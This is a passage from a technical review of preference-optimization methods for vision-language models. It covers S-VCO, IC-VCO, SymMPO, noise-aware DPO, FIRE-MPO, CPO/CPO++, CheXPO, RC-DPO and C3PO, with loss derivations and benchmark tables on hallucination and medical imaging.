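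| ScienceQA | Knowledge | 74.8 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 73.9 |

Across all measures, S-VCO improved this model by an average of 8.6% and LLaVA-1.5-7B by 12.2%, although the latter's MMVP score stayed at 56.0. The newer model's score fell slightly on ScienceQA, where the images hardly help.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the data. Ordinary DPO on MVC, which never compares two images, gave average gains of 4.7% and 7.5%, more than half of S-VCO's. Adding mDPO's extra terms did not improve on these gains for either model. The loss still matters, since SFT on both halves of every pair made LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave 2.0% worse on average, and S-VCO without the swapped half gained 6.0% instead of 8.6%. Wu and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average on these same benchmarks, which inflates every method's score to some degree, so I wouldn't read anything into a gap like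 the one on RealworldQA.

### The term that no longer cancels

DPO's derivation doesn't cover comparisons between two images. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the same question with different images. Subtracting the two rewards gives

$$r(x_1,y)-r(x_2,y)=\hat r(x_1,y)-\hat r(x_2,y)+\beta\,\big[\log Z(x_1)-\log Z(x_2)\big].$$

The two $Z$ terms cancel only when the image is the same on both sides of the comparison. Because the images differ here, the bracketed term remains, but mDPO's image term and all of S-VCO's terms omit it.

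A small example shows what that does. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose each of two images, A and B, has one right answer with reward 0.2 and one wrong answer with reward 0. What is right for A is wrong for B. The reference model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 for A, but only 0.3 for B. Then

$$Z(A)=0.9\,e^{2}+0.1\approx 6.75,\qquad Z(B)=0.3\,e^{2}+0.7\approx 2.92,$$

and the bracket times $\beta$ is about 0.084. Take the answer that is right for A. Its reward differs by 0.2 between the images, but in an ideally trained model $\hat r$ differs by only 0.116, partly because a probability of 0.9 has little room to rise. A loss without the bracket treats that 0.116 as the whole difference and keeps pushing past the ideal.

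*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) had already described the problem and traced it to the gradient. The bracket belongs inside the factor that sets each pair's update weight, so without it some pairs count for too much and others for too little. The error is small in the example, where the weight at the ideal point is 0.47 instead of 0.45. Nobody can compute the error for a real model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text.

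One could also treat the image term as a contrastive loss in its own right, without claiming that it follows from DPO's derivation. The loss then lacks a theoretical guarantee because of the missing bracket, and experiments would have to show whether the omission does any harm.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, restore the cancellation by showing the model both images at once. Their method, In-Context Visual Contrastive Optimization (IC-VCO), puts the original image $m$ and the altered image $m'$ into one input $M$ and adds an instruction to respond based on the first or the second. With $\hat x$ pointing to the original image and $\hat x'$ to the altered one, the two preferences are

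$$(M,\hat x,y)\succ(M,\hat x,y')\qquad\text{and}\qquad(M,\hat x',y')\succ(M,\hat x',y).$$

Each comparison now has a single input, so $Z$ cancels. The images are in random order, so the model can't identify the better answer from the instruction alone.

Most users will show the model one image, so Deng and colleagues also train it with ordinary single-image DPO and with anchors like mDPO's. A further term moves the single-image preference towards the two-image one, but only when the model ranks the pair correctly with both images and is more confident than with one.

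SymMPO, the method from *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, makes $Z$ cancel more simply. It compares two answers under one image, then compares the same two answers under the other image with the preference reversed. The drugs-and-suitcase pairs have the same structure, but SymMPO adds a term that regulates the margins.

Deng and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with each method on about 19,000 edited image pairs and averaged the scores over five benchmarks. They had to omit one term from SymMPO because that term needs extra annotations.

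| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.40 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 62.02 | 66.24 |
| S-VCO | 61.41 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 62.11 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 63.35 | 66.82 |

IC-VCO scores highest on both models, but it is doubtful that the cancellation explains this. SymMPO also has the cancellation, yet it scores about the same as mDPO, which does not. IC-VCO's lead on LLaVA-OneVision is only half a point, and each method has only one reported score, with no spread over repeated runs. On AMBER's questions about relations between objects, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's score fell from 74.51 before any training to 70.47 after IC-VCO. Deng and colleagues suspect the data is the cause, since only 828 of the 19,453 edits concern relations.

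They also tested the mismatch more directly. With one image at a time, a loss that compares images scored 1.97 points below ordinary DPO when the rejected images were fully synthetic and 0.56 points below when they were local edits. But this loss differs from DPO in more than $Z$, since DPO compares answers rather than images. Synthetic images are also easier to reject by their style, which could produce the same pattern.

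A cleaner test kept both images in view and compared the same answer under the two instructions, so the inputs differed only in which image the instruction named. This reintroduced a mismatch in $Z$, and performance fell again, but by less. The mismatch therefore probably does some harm, though not much in this setting. Removing the anchors lowered IC-VCO's performance by 2.20 points, more than removing any other component tested.

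### Bad answers from degraded inputs

The mismatch doesn't arise if the degraded input is used only to produce bad answers. In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) start from RLAIF-V, an existing set of images, questions and answer pairs. They have LLaVA-1.5-7B answer each question twice more, once with all the visual information masked and once with all the text masked.

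When the model answers without the picture, it falls back on its language prior and may call a polar bear brown. If the question is removed instead, it tends to describe details that nobody asked about. Both answers serve as rejected answers, paired with RLAIF-V's original chosen answer, and the model sees the full image and question during training. A drawback is that the two answers in a pair again differ in wording, so the model may be able to tell them apart by wording alone.

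Some of the labels are also wrong. If the photograph shows a brown bear, the model may get the colour right without seeing it, and training then pushes down a correct answer. To limit the damage, Zhang and colleagues replace the DPO loss for these pairs with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NaPO}}=\frac{1-\sigma(m)^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1,$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(m)$. At $q=1$ it is simply $1-\sigma(m)$, which can never exceed 1 however badly the model ranks the pair. Differentiating gives an update weight of $\sigma(m)^q\,\sigma(-m)$, which is DPO's weight times an extra factor:

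| Preference probability $\sigma(m)$ | Weight, DPO | Weight, $q=0.5$ | Weight, $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The bottom row is a pair on which the model strongly disagrees with the label. DPO gives it nearly the maximum weight, and the noise-aware loss gives it much less, which is desirable if the label is wrong. But the margin alone can't distinguish a mislabelled pair from a correctly labelled one that contradicts a shortcut, and Li and colleagues' reweighting of reward models gives *more* weight to the second kind. They could do this because they had a text-only model to compare against, while Zhang and colleagues have only the margin.

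During training, $q$ is set to $1-\sigma(\alpha\psi)$, where $\psi$ is the average margin over a batch and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. In a manual check of 100 examples, wrongly labelled pairs tended to have smaller margins, so batches with small margins get a larger $q$ and more protection against wrong labels. Because $q$ is the same for the whole batch, a wrongly labelled pair gets no more protection than the other pairs in its batch.

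The main test was VLind-Bench, which measures reliance on language priors and on common-sense assumptions. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.0 on both before training, which suggests a general failure, such as giving every question the same answer. DPO on RLAIF-V raised the scores to 25.4 for language priors and 39.4 for common sense, while the noise-aware method raised them to 44.0 and 58.9. With the 13-billion-parameter version, the noise-aware method's lead over DPO was much smaller, at 25.1 against 21.2 for language priors and 42.1 against 37.1 for common sense.

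Both the data and the loss contributed. Plain DPO on the enlarged dataset scored 32.2 and 43.4 with the smaller model, between the other two results. mDPO on RLAIF-V scored only 0.4 and 0.3, although it reduced hallucinations on other benchmarks about as much as DPO did. So a model can invent fewer objects and still answer from its language prior when the picture shows something unusual.

### What else an alteration changes

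A model learns the intended lesson from a rejected image only if the intended difference is the easiest one to detect, but every common alteration also introduces other differences.

| Alteration | Intended change | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Removes some of the evidence | Framing and scale; the crop may miss the evidence or keep it |
| Noise over the whole image | Blurs the evidence | The texture of everything else |
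| Random or retrieved image | Shows different content | The whole scene; the old answer may still fit |
| Image generated from a caption | Changes one described detail | Everything the caption doesn't mention, plus the generator's style |
| Local edit | Changes one detail | Traces of the editing; occasional failed edits |
| Noise on a lesion | Hides one finding | A visible patch of noise, and whatever else lies under it |

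Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of altered image within mDPO. Crops of "0–20%" gave the lowest share of answers with invented objects, 27.0%, compared with 33.7% for crops of 20–50%, 32.3% for standard image augmentation and 40.7% for random images. It is unclear whether a "0–20%" crop keeps up to a fifth of the image or removes it, but they say the result contains too little visual information, which fits keeping it better. Random images did worst, probably because they are too easy to reject.

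Retrieving a similar image makes the rejected image harder to spot. CPO++, a method for training on reasoning chains, also uses retrieved images. But a retrieved image is a different photograph, with its own lighting and background.

Deng and colleagues had one model plan a local edit to the original image that would make a false detail in the rejected answer true, or a true detail in the chosen answer false. An image editor made the edit, and the planning model checked the result. CLIP similarity to the original averaged 94.72 for edited images and 72.88 for images generated from text. The edited pairs were harder to rank during training, and switching to them improved every method on both models tested, by 0.08 to 1.23 points.

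When two images in a pair are very similar, the edit may have failed. Partly for this reason, Wu and colleagues discard pairs whose DINOv2 similarity is too high, so the differences within their "minimal" pairs are minimal in meaning more than in pixels. S-VCO's average gain fell from 8.6% to 6.8% with unfiltered pairs, although those pairs also lacked the text rewritten by GPT-4o.

### Noise on the lesion

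In a medical image, the evidence for an answer may occupy only a small area. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) introduces FIRE-MPO, which alters only that area and keeps the chosen answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$ nearly identical. If the model's own answer contains a medical error, another language model corrects just the wrong words to make $y^+$, and the original becomes $y^-$. If the model's answer is right, the other language model inserts a plausible error to make $y^-$, and the original becomes $y^+$. The preference loss includes only the words that differ.

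To make the altered image, the software adds strong random noise to the region relevant to the question. GPT-4o-mini first turns each question and its correct answer into a short phrase naming that region, such as "brain infarction" or "chest tube". MedSAM3, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, then finds the region in the image. Some questions, such as those about the type of scan, have no such region. For those, and when MedSAM3 finds nothing, the software adds weaker noise to the whole image.

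With $v$ for the original image and $v'$ for the noisy one, the preference loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(v,q,y^+)-\hat r(v,q,y^-)\big)-\gamma\log\sigma\big(\hat r(v',q,y^-)-\hat r(v',q,y^+)\big).$$

On the noisy image the preference is reversed, so the model learns to favour the *wrong* answer. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues do this to discourage right answers that the visible evidence doesn't support. The method is blunt, because the sensible response to a hidden lesion would be that one can't tell, and the pair contains no such answer. However, each comparison uses a single image, so the normalising term $Z$ cancels.

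They set $\gamma$ to 0.1, which limits the harm from the flipped preference but also makes it weak against shortcuts. A model that ignores the image gives $y^+$ the same margin $m$ in both terms, so its loss is lowest at $m=\log(1/\gamma)\approx 2.3$. The earlier calculation gave about the same margin for a wording rule that worked for nine pairs in ten. A text-only rule can still lower this loss a good deal.

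They trained HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, and tested it on two sets of questions about medical images (SLAKE and VQA-RAD) and on writing chest X-ray reports (IU-Xray). The average score was 61.21 before training, 64.46 after DPO, 64.82 after mDPO and 69.71 after FIRE-MPO. With Qwen3-VL-4B the average rose from 63.24 to 67.41, while DPO lowered it slightly. To see what the image contributes, they kept everything else in FIRE-MPO and varied the image term:

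| Image term | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | IU-Xray | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.48 | 58.76 | 81.79 | 69.34 |
| Right answer: original image over noisy image | 63.05 | 58.09 | 77.73 | 66.29 |
| Right answer with original over wrong answer with noisy | 65.60 | 59.64 | 79.48 | 68.24 |
| Noisy image: wrong answer over right answer | 68.14 | 60.31 | 80.70 | 69.72 |

The flipped preference adds 0.38 points on average and makes the reports slightly worse, so nearly all of FIRE-MPO's advantage over DPO comes from its other parts: the closely matched answers, the loss on the differing words and a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Adding an image term like mDPO's lowers the score by 3 points. Both terms that compare across images hurt performance, while the one that stays within a single image does not, as expected if the $Z$ mismatch mattered. Another possible explanation is that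 comparing a clean image with a noisy one teaches the model to detect noise.

The location of the noise made more difference. With the flipped preference, noise on the lesion averaged 69.72, compared with 68.37 for noise over the whole image, 61.67 for cropping and 60.74 for a black image. Cropping had been the best choice in mDPO. One likely reason it did worse here is that a crop can leave the lesion in view, in which case the flipped preference trains the model to give a wrong answer about a visible lesion.

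In the chest drain example, the effect of the flipped preference depends largely on where the noise falls. If the noise hides the collapsed lung but leaves the drain visible, the flipped preference penalises a model that still answers "pneumothorax" because of the drain. But a drain often runs through the space where the air collects, so noise there can hide both. The model could also learn to switch its answer whenever it detects a patch of noise. Ruling that out would require images with noise in an irrelevant area and the original preference unchanged. MoD-DPO, a related method, is partly designed to train models to keep their answers under irrelevant changes.

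## How are altered reasoning steps turned into a training signal?

Many multimodal models write a reasoning chain before they answer, so the answer depends on that text as well as on the image. If a word in the chain tends to occur with a particular answer, the model can use that word as a shortcut. *Walking the Tightrope* (Yang, Lu and Yu, 2025) gives an example from a model that reads chest X-rays. The model described an asymmetric "lung opacity" (a whitish area) in the right middle lobe as a possible sign of pneumonia. It gave "opacity" about the same probability at that point, and the two terms mean the same thing in this sentence. But replacing "lung opacity" with "opacity" changed which diseases the model predicted.

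*Towards Robust Endogenous Reasoning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers and a fourth, gives the probabilities for Qwen2.5-VL after DPO training on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of about 372,000 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. With one wording and then the other, the model's probabilities were 0.52 and 0.33 for atelectasis (lung tissue that has lost its air), 0.53 and 0.37 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and 0.52 and 0.48 for pneumonia. Yang and colleagues call the two diagnoses opposite for each of these conditions, which is true if the cut-off is 0.5, though the probability of pneumonia differed by only 0.04. The probability of pneumothorax differed the most (0.41 and 0.05), but both values were below the cut-off.

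They also plot how much attention the model pays to each part of the image as it writes. After the swap, attention to the relevant areas largely disappears. But the two sentences in this plot differ by more than one word. One goes on to mention the right middle lobe and pneumonia, while the other mentions the top of the right lung and describes the finding as nonspecific, so one would expect attention to differ anyway. The example shows that a harmless change of wording can affect a diagnosis, but not how often this happens or whether lost attention is the cause.

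### From a true report to a false one

The proposed remedy, Counterfactual Preference Optimization (CPO), trains the model to prefer a radiologist's report over a rewritten version that supports a different disease. The report's findings serve as the reasoning chain, and a final line names the disease.

To produce the false versions, Yang and colleagues first used Med-PaLM, a medical language model, to extract a graph from 160,208 MIMIC-CXR reports. The graph contains 12 diseases and 53 attributes, which are signs a radiologist might see, such as low lung volume. It labels the relationships between them as association, irrelevance or exclusion. For example, emphysema and atelectasis exclude each other because emphysema overinflates the lungs and atelectasis shrinks them.

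Med-PaLM then receives a real report, the graph and the name of a target disease, and writes a version of the report that shows this disease in the same format. The graph is there to keep the false report medically plausible, so that the model can't reject it just for being absurd. In the example that Yang and colleagues print, the patient has an enlarged heart and the target disease is pneumonia:

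| Part of the report | Radiologist's version (chosen) | Rewritten version (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | Moderately enlarged, more than before | Moderately enlarged |
| Consolidation | None | In the right lower lobe |
| Pneumothorax | None | None |
| Lower corners of the lungs | Slightly blunted: a small effusion or scarring | Slightly blunted: a small effusion |
| Area around the lung roots | Denser: possible congestion | Denser: congestion, possibly pneumonia |
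| Diagnosis | Cardiomegaly | Pneumonia |

The decisive edit concerns consolidation, a typical sign of pneumonia in which lung tissue fills with fluid or other material instead of air. A model can identify the correct report by checking the right lower lobe. The other edits are less useful. The rewritten version adds an opening phrase naming the X-ray views, no longer says that the heart has grown, and drops the possibility of scarring. It still describes an enlarged heart but leaves it out of the diagnosis.

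CPO applies the ordinary DPO loss to whole reports instead of short answers. The preferred and rejected reports are paired with the same image, so the normalising term $Z$ cancels. CPO's new contribution is its choice of rejected text.

The resulting dataset, CXR-CounterFact, contains 320,416 altered chains. This is exactly twice the number of reports used to build the graph, which suggests two rewrites per report. CPO training probably used only part of the dataset. Yang and colleagues ran 7,750 steps with a batch size of 4 on four processors, which covers 31,000 pairs, or 124,000 if each processor had its own batch. They froze the image encoder and the text decoder, which would leave only the layers between them to be trained.

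### What else separates the two reports

A radiologist wrote every chosen report and Med-PaLM wrote every rejected one, so any feature of Med-PaLM's style that radiologists don't share identifies the rejected report in every pair. This is the $p=1$ case from the earlier calculation, where a model can bring the loss close to zero from wording alone. The names of diseases and signs are a less reliable clue, because a phrase such as "focal consolidation" appears in the chosen report when the patient has pneumonia and in the rejected one when Med-PaLM has invented the finding.

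Some rejected reports may also be partly true, because 40.87% of patients in MIMIC-CXR have two or more diseases. If the patient has the target disease, the rewritten report can describe it correctly, and training then makes the model less likely to generate that description.

The pairs also don't directly address the word swap that motivated them. That swap changed the wording but kept the meaning, so the diagnosis should have stayed the same. CPO's pairs change the meaning and train the model to reject the false version. A model could learn from them to check for consolidation and still react to the word "lung".

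### Self-written chains and look-alike images

In CPO++, the method in the 2026 follow-up, the model being trained, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, extracts the graph itself instead of relying on Med-PaLM. It then writes a reasoning chain for an image and replaces key attributes with others from the graph to make the rejected chains. Using the same model for both steps makes the method easier to apply to other fields. Yang and colleagues also apply it to driving, where the graph contains objects such as cars and attributes such as location and speed. The chosen and rejected chains still differ in style, because people write the chosen ones and the model writes the rejected ones.

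CPO++ also adds rejected images. It breaks the true report into attributes and retrieves X-rays with similar attributes. The model then has to match the report to one X-ray from a set containing the original and these look-alikes. If it gives a look-alike a higher matching probability than the original, that look-alike becomes a rejected image for the report, so the training set concentrates on images that the model confuses.

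This filter has a weakness, because a report can fit more than one X-ray. Many patients have a small effusion (fluid around the lung) on the left side, and a short report may mention nothing else. If the model matches that report to another such patient's X-ray, it has made no real mistake, but the procedure still treats the match as wrong and lowers the probability of a true report.

Yang and colleagues give the same loss for CPO++ as for CPO, with the same image on both sides. For the look-alike cases, this would compare a report with itself. They presumably mean a loss like mDPO's image term, which would compare the true report under the original X-ray with the same report under the look-alike. $Z$ would again not cancel.

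### Results on data like the training data

The main test was MS-CXR-T, which has 1,326 cases drawn from MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied the training data. The table gives accuracy for five findings. All four models start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the last three were also given preference training after SFT.

| Finding | SFT | DPO | CPO | CPO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 54.9 | 63.2 | 77.7 | 77.0 |
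| Pleural effusion | 71.7 | 72.4 | 72.7 | 78.1 |
| Pneumonia | 70.0 | 76.7 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| Pneumothorax | 95.9 | 93.5 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Oedema | 76.5 | 76.3 | 75.3 | 78.4 |
| Average | 73.8 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 83.3 |

According to the project page for *Walking the Tightrope*, DPO used random negatives as the rejected reports. CPO uses the same loss, so its 5.4-point lead over DPO should come from its choice of rejected reports. Nearly all of that lead comes from consolidation (14.5 points) and pneumonia (10.7), which often occur together. CPO++ adds another 1.5 points, mainly from pleural effusion and oedema (fluid in the lungs). None of the preference methods beat SFT on pneumothorax, the disease in the chest drain example.

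These results make it unlikely that the model learned only to recognise Med-PaLM's style, since that wouldn't have helped it classify X-rays. But they don't show that it reads the images better. If the SFT model diagnosed pneumonia too often, and many rewrites added a false pneumonia, CPO could raise accuracy by making the model more reluctant to diagnose it. Separate error rates for patients with and without the disease would help settle this.

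An experiment in the first version of the CPO paper suggests that the reasoning chains account for less than half of the gain. Yang and colleagues trained one model on pairs that contained only the true and false diagnoses. It scored 78.3, compared with 73.8 for SFT and 81.8 for CPO with the chains. DPO with chains scored 74.9 in this experiment rather than 76.4, a difference as large as CPO++'s lead over CPO.

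The best earlier method in the comparison, CoCa-CXR, averaged 69.2, below even SFT. Several of these earlier methods come from work on tracking change between successive X-rays, so the comparisons among the four Qwen models are more informative.

To evaluate report writing, Yang and colleagues compared the models' text with 5,159 reports written by radiologists from MIMIC-CXR. BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 measure how many of the model's one- to four-word sequences also appear in the radiologist's report. ROUGE-L measures the longest shared sequence, which may have gaps. METEOR also counts synonyms as matches, and CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases. Higher scores are better on all these metrics.

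| Score | Best other method | DPO | CPO | CPO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.426 | 0.429 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.271 | 0.256 | 0.288 | 0.286 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.191 | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.193 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.158 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.165 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.326 | 0.316 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| METEOR | 0.181 | 0.260 | 0.236 | 0.271 |
| CIDEr | 0.362 | 0.352 | 0.375 | 0.378 |

CPO++ scores highest on every metric except BLEU-2, where CPO is slightly ahead. CPO scores below DPO on METEOR and below other methods on BLEU-3, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. All these metrics measure similarity to a radiologist's wording, and preference training raised the probability of radiologists' reports, so a model could improve its scores by learning their style. The metrics are also a poor check on facts, because replacing "left" with "right" in a long report makes it wrong but hardly changes its score.

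The driving tests used BDD-X, a collection of driving scenes with written descriptions of what the car does and why. Training used 5,597 examples and testing used 656. The first three scores in the table are for the model's reasoning, and the last three are for its description of the action.

| Method | Reasoning: BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | Action: BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
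| Best other method | 0.183 | 0.458 | 1.022 | 0.357 | 0.307 | 2.608 |
| CPO | 0.182 | 0.462 | 0.990 | 0.355 | 0.298 | 2.631 |
| CPO++ | 0.195 | 0.477 | 1.045 | 0.363 | 0.319 | 2.734 |

CPO++ has the best result on all six scores, while CPO trails another method on four. HoP, a rival driving model, had a slightly higher CIDEr score than CPO++ on the easy scenes (1.210 against 1.208), but CPO++ scored higher on the hard scenes (0.642 against 0.604). The driving comparisons include no SFT or DPO version of the same Qwen model, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from altered chains rather than the base model.

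### Real text as the rejected rationale

One way to remove the difference in style is to take both texts from the same source. In *CheXPO*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this for questions about chest X-rays. Each training answer, which they call a rationale, consists of a short answer, such as "left lung", and an explanation that GPT-4o wrote with access to the radiologist's report. They first trained Phi-3.5 Vision, an open model with 4.2 billion parameters, with SFT on about 640,000 rationales.

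To build the preference pairs, they ran this model on a small sample of the training questions, 2.7% in the larger of their two runs. Where its short answer was wrong, the model's own response became the rejected item and the GPT-4o rationale the chosen one. For each error, they then retrieved the ten most similar training examples, based on image, question and rationale together, and ran the model on those too. The model got about 55% of the retrieved examples wrong, compared with about 25% of a plain sample.

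Among the retrieved examples, some answers are right but uncertain. The software measures certainty by the average log-probability of the tokens in the short answer,

$$p=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. An answer counts as uncertain if $p$ is below −0.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.74 per token. The model has made no error here that could serve as a rejected item, so the software constructs one.

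It does so with three pools of plausible mistakes, because errors about anatomy, abnormality and severity made up over 70% of the model's failures. The anatomy pool swaps "left lung" for "right lung", the abnormality pool swaps diseases that doctors may confuse, such as pneumonia and pulmonary oedema, and the severity pool swaps terms such as "mild" and "severe". The software puts the wrong answer in front of the model's original explanation, which gives a text that may contradict itself. It therefore searches the dataset for the existing rationale that most resembles this text:

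$$\bar y=\arg\max_{k}\;\big\langle f(T_k),\, f([\bar a; e])\big\rangle.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the wrong answer, $e$ the explanation, $T_k$ a rationale in the dataset, and $f$ the text encoder of BioMedCLIP, a model that represents medical images and text as vectors. The retrieved rationale $\bar y$ becomes the rejected item in an ordinary DPO loss. GPT-4o wrote both texts in each pair, so style doesn't reveal which one is rejected. However, the formula doesn't guarantee that the rejected text is false for this X-ray, since a rationale from a similar patient may also fit this one.

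After SFT, the model answered 73.20% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 77.34% with 20,000 preference pairs and to 79.74% with 30,000. It went from 71.46% to 80.68% on abnormality questions, from 43.86% to 49.35% on anatomy and from 62.16% to 69.12% on severity. Liang and colleagues scored only the short answers, by exact match, so these results don't show whether the explanations improved. They note that the SFT model sometimes reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

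They also compared three ways of choosing the pairs. Pairs from a uniform sample helped at first, but the benefit levelled off after about 1,000. Pairs built only from the model's errors kept helping up to about 10,000, and adding the constructed rationales extended the improvement beyond that. This supports using altered rationales once a model's own errors have become repetitive. However, the pairs swap one disease for another, so they don't target the drain shortcut. Testing that shortcut would take pairs that separate a disease from the device used to treat it.

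### The same answer after a different chain

A model can also lower the loss by improving its answers while leaving its reasoning largely unchanged. *Reasoning Matters* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with OPA-DPO, an earlier method that trains on corrected versions of a model's own outputs. It compared OPA-DPO with a variant whose chosen and rejected responses shared a reasoning chain and differed only in the answer. The variant reduced invented objects about as much as the full method. Even after OPA-DPO training, the chains contained more invented objects than the answers did. This fits the CPO experiment, in which pairs of diagnoses alone produced more than half of the gain.

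Their own method, reasoning-conditioned DPO (RC-DPO), adds a comparison in which the answer stays fixed and the chain varies. Write $c_w$ for a good chain, $c_l$ for a corrupted one and $a_w$ for the right answer. The probability of a complete response is the probability of the chain times that of the answer given the chain, so

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w,a_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(c_l,a_w\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(c_l\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,c_w)}{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,c_l)}.$$

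Ordinary DPO on complete responses already contains the first term on the right. Kong and colleagues therefore turn only the second into a new loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RC}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,c_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid x,c_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,c_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w\mid x,c_l)}\right).$$

They add this to the ordinary DPO loss with a weight of 0.1. The two sides now condition on different chains, so the $Z$ terms don't cancel here either.

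It is debatable whether the answer should depend on the chain in this way. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after the good chain and 0.6 after the corrupted one. Training could produce a model that checks the image again and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 after either chain, or one that follows the chain closely and gives it 0.8 after the good chain and 0.3 after the corrupted one. With $\beta=0.1$, the first model has a margin of −0.03 and a loss of 0.71, and the second has a margin of +0.07 and a loss of 0.66. The new loss therefore favours the second model, although the first is more accurate after either chain. By contrast, Yang and colleagues count it as a success when CPO++ still gives the right answer despite false reasoning in the prompt.

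However, if a model's answer doesn't depend on its chain of reasoning, the chain doesn't show why the model gave that answer, and correcting the chain won't correct the answer. RC-DPO makes the most sense when the chains are usually good, and part of its procedure aims to make them good. Starting from 5,000 examples, the model searches over possible reasoning steps using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out branches and spends more effort on the promising ones. A separate verifier scores each complete attempt on how well it fits the image, how logical it is and whether its answer is correct. The highest-scoring attempt becomes the good chain.

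To make the corrupted chain, the software takes an ordinary response from the model, measures how strongly each word or word fragment attends to the image, and deletes the top 20%. This removes much of the visual evidence without needing another model to generate a false version. But it also leaves incomplete sentences, and a model can learn to reject these without checking the chain against the image. Kong and colleagues leave subtler errors, such as small logical inconsistencies, to future work.

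The tests of RC-DPO used four open reasoning models with about 7 billion parameters each. The models described 300 photographs, and the main measure was the percentage of responses that mentioned an object not in the picture. RC-DPO lowered this percentage for all four models. For R1-Onevision, it fell from 36.7% to 21.7%, while OPA-DPO raised it to 40.0%. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, RC-DPO raised R1-Onevision's accuracy on the standard questions from 76.83% to 87.27%. But OPA-DPO reached 85.53%, so most of that gain didn't require the new loss. Removing the new loss from RC-DPO increased invented objects more than removing the tree search or the attention-based deletion did.

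### Revised chains and induced mistakes

Another approach uses a stronger model to correct the chain and induces the model being trained to write worse ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with that of RC-DPO, present a version called C3PO in *Seeing Through the Chain*. They found that two reasoning models pay less attention to the image than Qwen2.5-VL, which answers without a separate chain. They also found that answers almost never contained invented objects when the chain contained none, but usually did when the chain contained some. They interpret this as errors passing from the chain to the answer, but the comparison doesn't rule out that a difficult image causes errors in both.

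C3PO first improves the reasoning chains by removing filler. It uses a scoring model called LLMLingua-2 to rate the importance of each token, deletes the lowest-rated 10%, and uses SFT to train the multimodal model to write the shorter version. RC-DPO also deletes tokens, but it removes those most closely tied to the image to make a bad chain.

For the preference stage, Qwen3-VL, a stronger open model, receives the image, the question, the correct answer and the chain that the model wrote. It goes through the chain sentence by sentence and corrects claims that the image doesn't support. The corrected chain is the chosen item, and it competes with three rejected ones:

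- the model's original chain,
- a chain that the model wrote after the software had masked 30% of the image,
- a chain that the model wrote after a prompt telling it to rely on its language prior and partly ignore the image.

Write $z_{\mathrm{rev}}$ for the corrected chain and $\mathcal{N}$ for the set of rejected chains. The loss for the chains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RE}}=-\sum_{z_l\in\mathcal{N}}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_{\mathrm{rev}}\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_{\mathrm{rev}}\mid v,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_l\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_l\mid v,x)}\right).$$

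The model sees the intact image $v$ and the normal question $x$ throughout this stage, so $Z$ cancels. It also cancels in the method of Zhang and colleagues, which uses masked inputs only to collect bad answers. Fang and colleagues add an ordinary DPO loss on reasoning chains and answers together, as well as anchors like those in mDPO.

The three kinds of rejected chain provide different training signals. The original chain shares most of its sentences with the corrected one, so the differences point to actual errors. If Qwen3-VL makes no corrections, the two chains are identical and the comparison has no effect on training. The induced chains always differ from the corrected one, but in many ways at once, including style.

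Fang and colleagues trained five reasoning models with about 20,000 examples. Three of them also appear in the RC-DPO experiments, with the same measure of responses that mention an invented object:

| Model | Kong and colleagues: before | OPA-DPO | RC-DPO | Fang and colleagues: before | OPA-DPO | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 40.0% | 21.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 35.0% |
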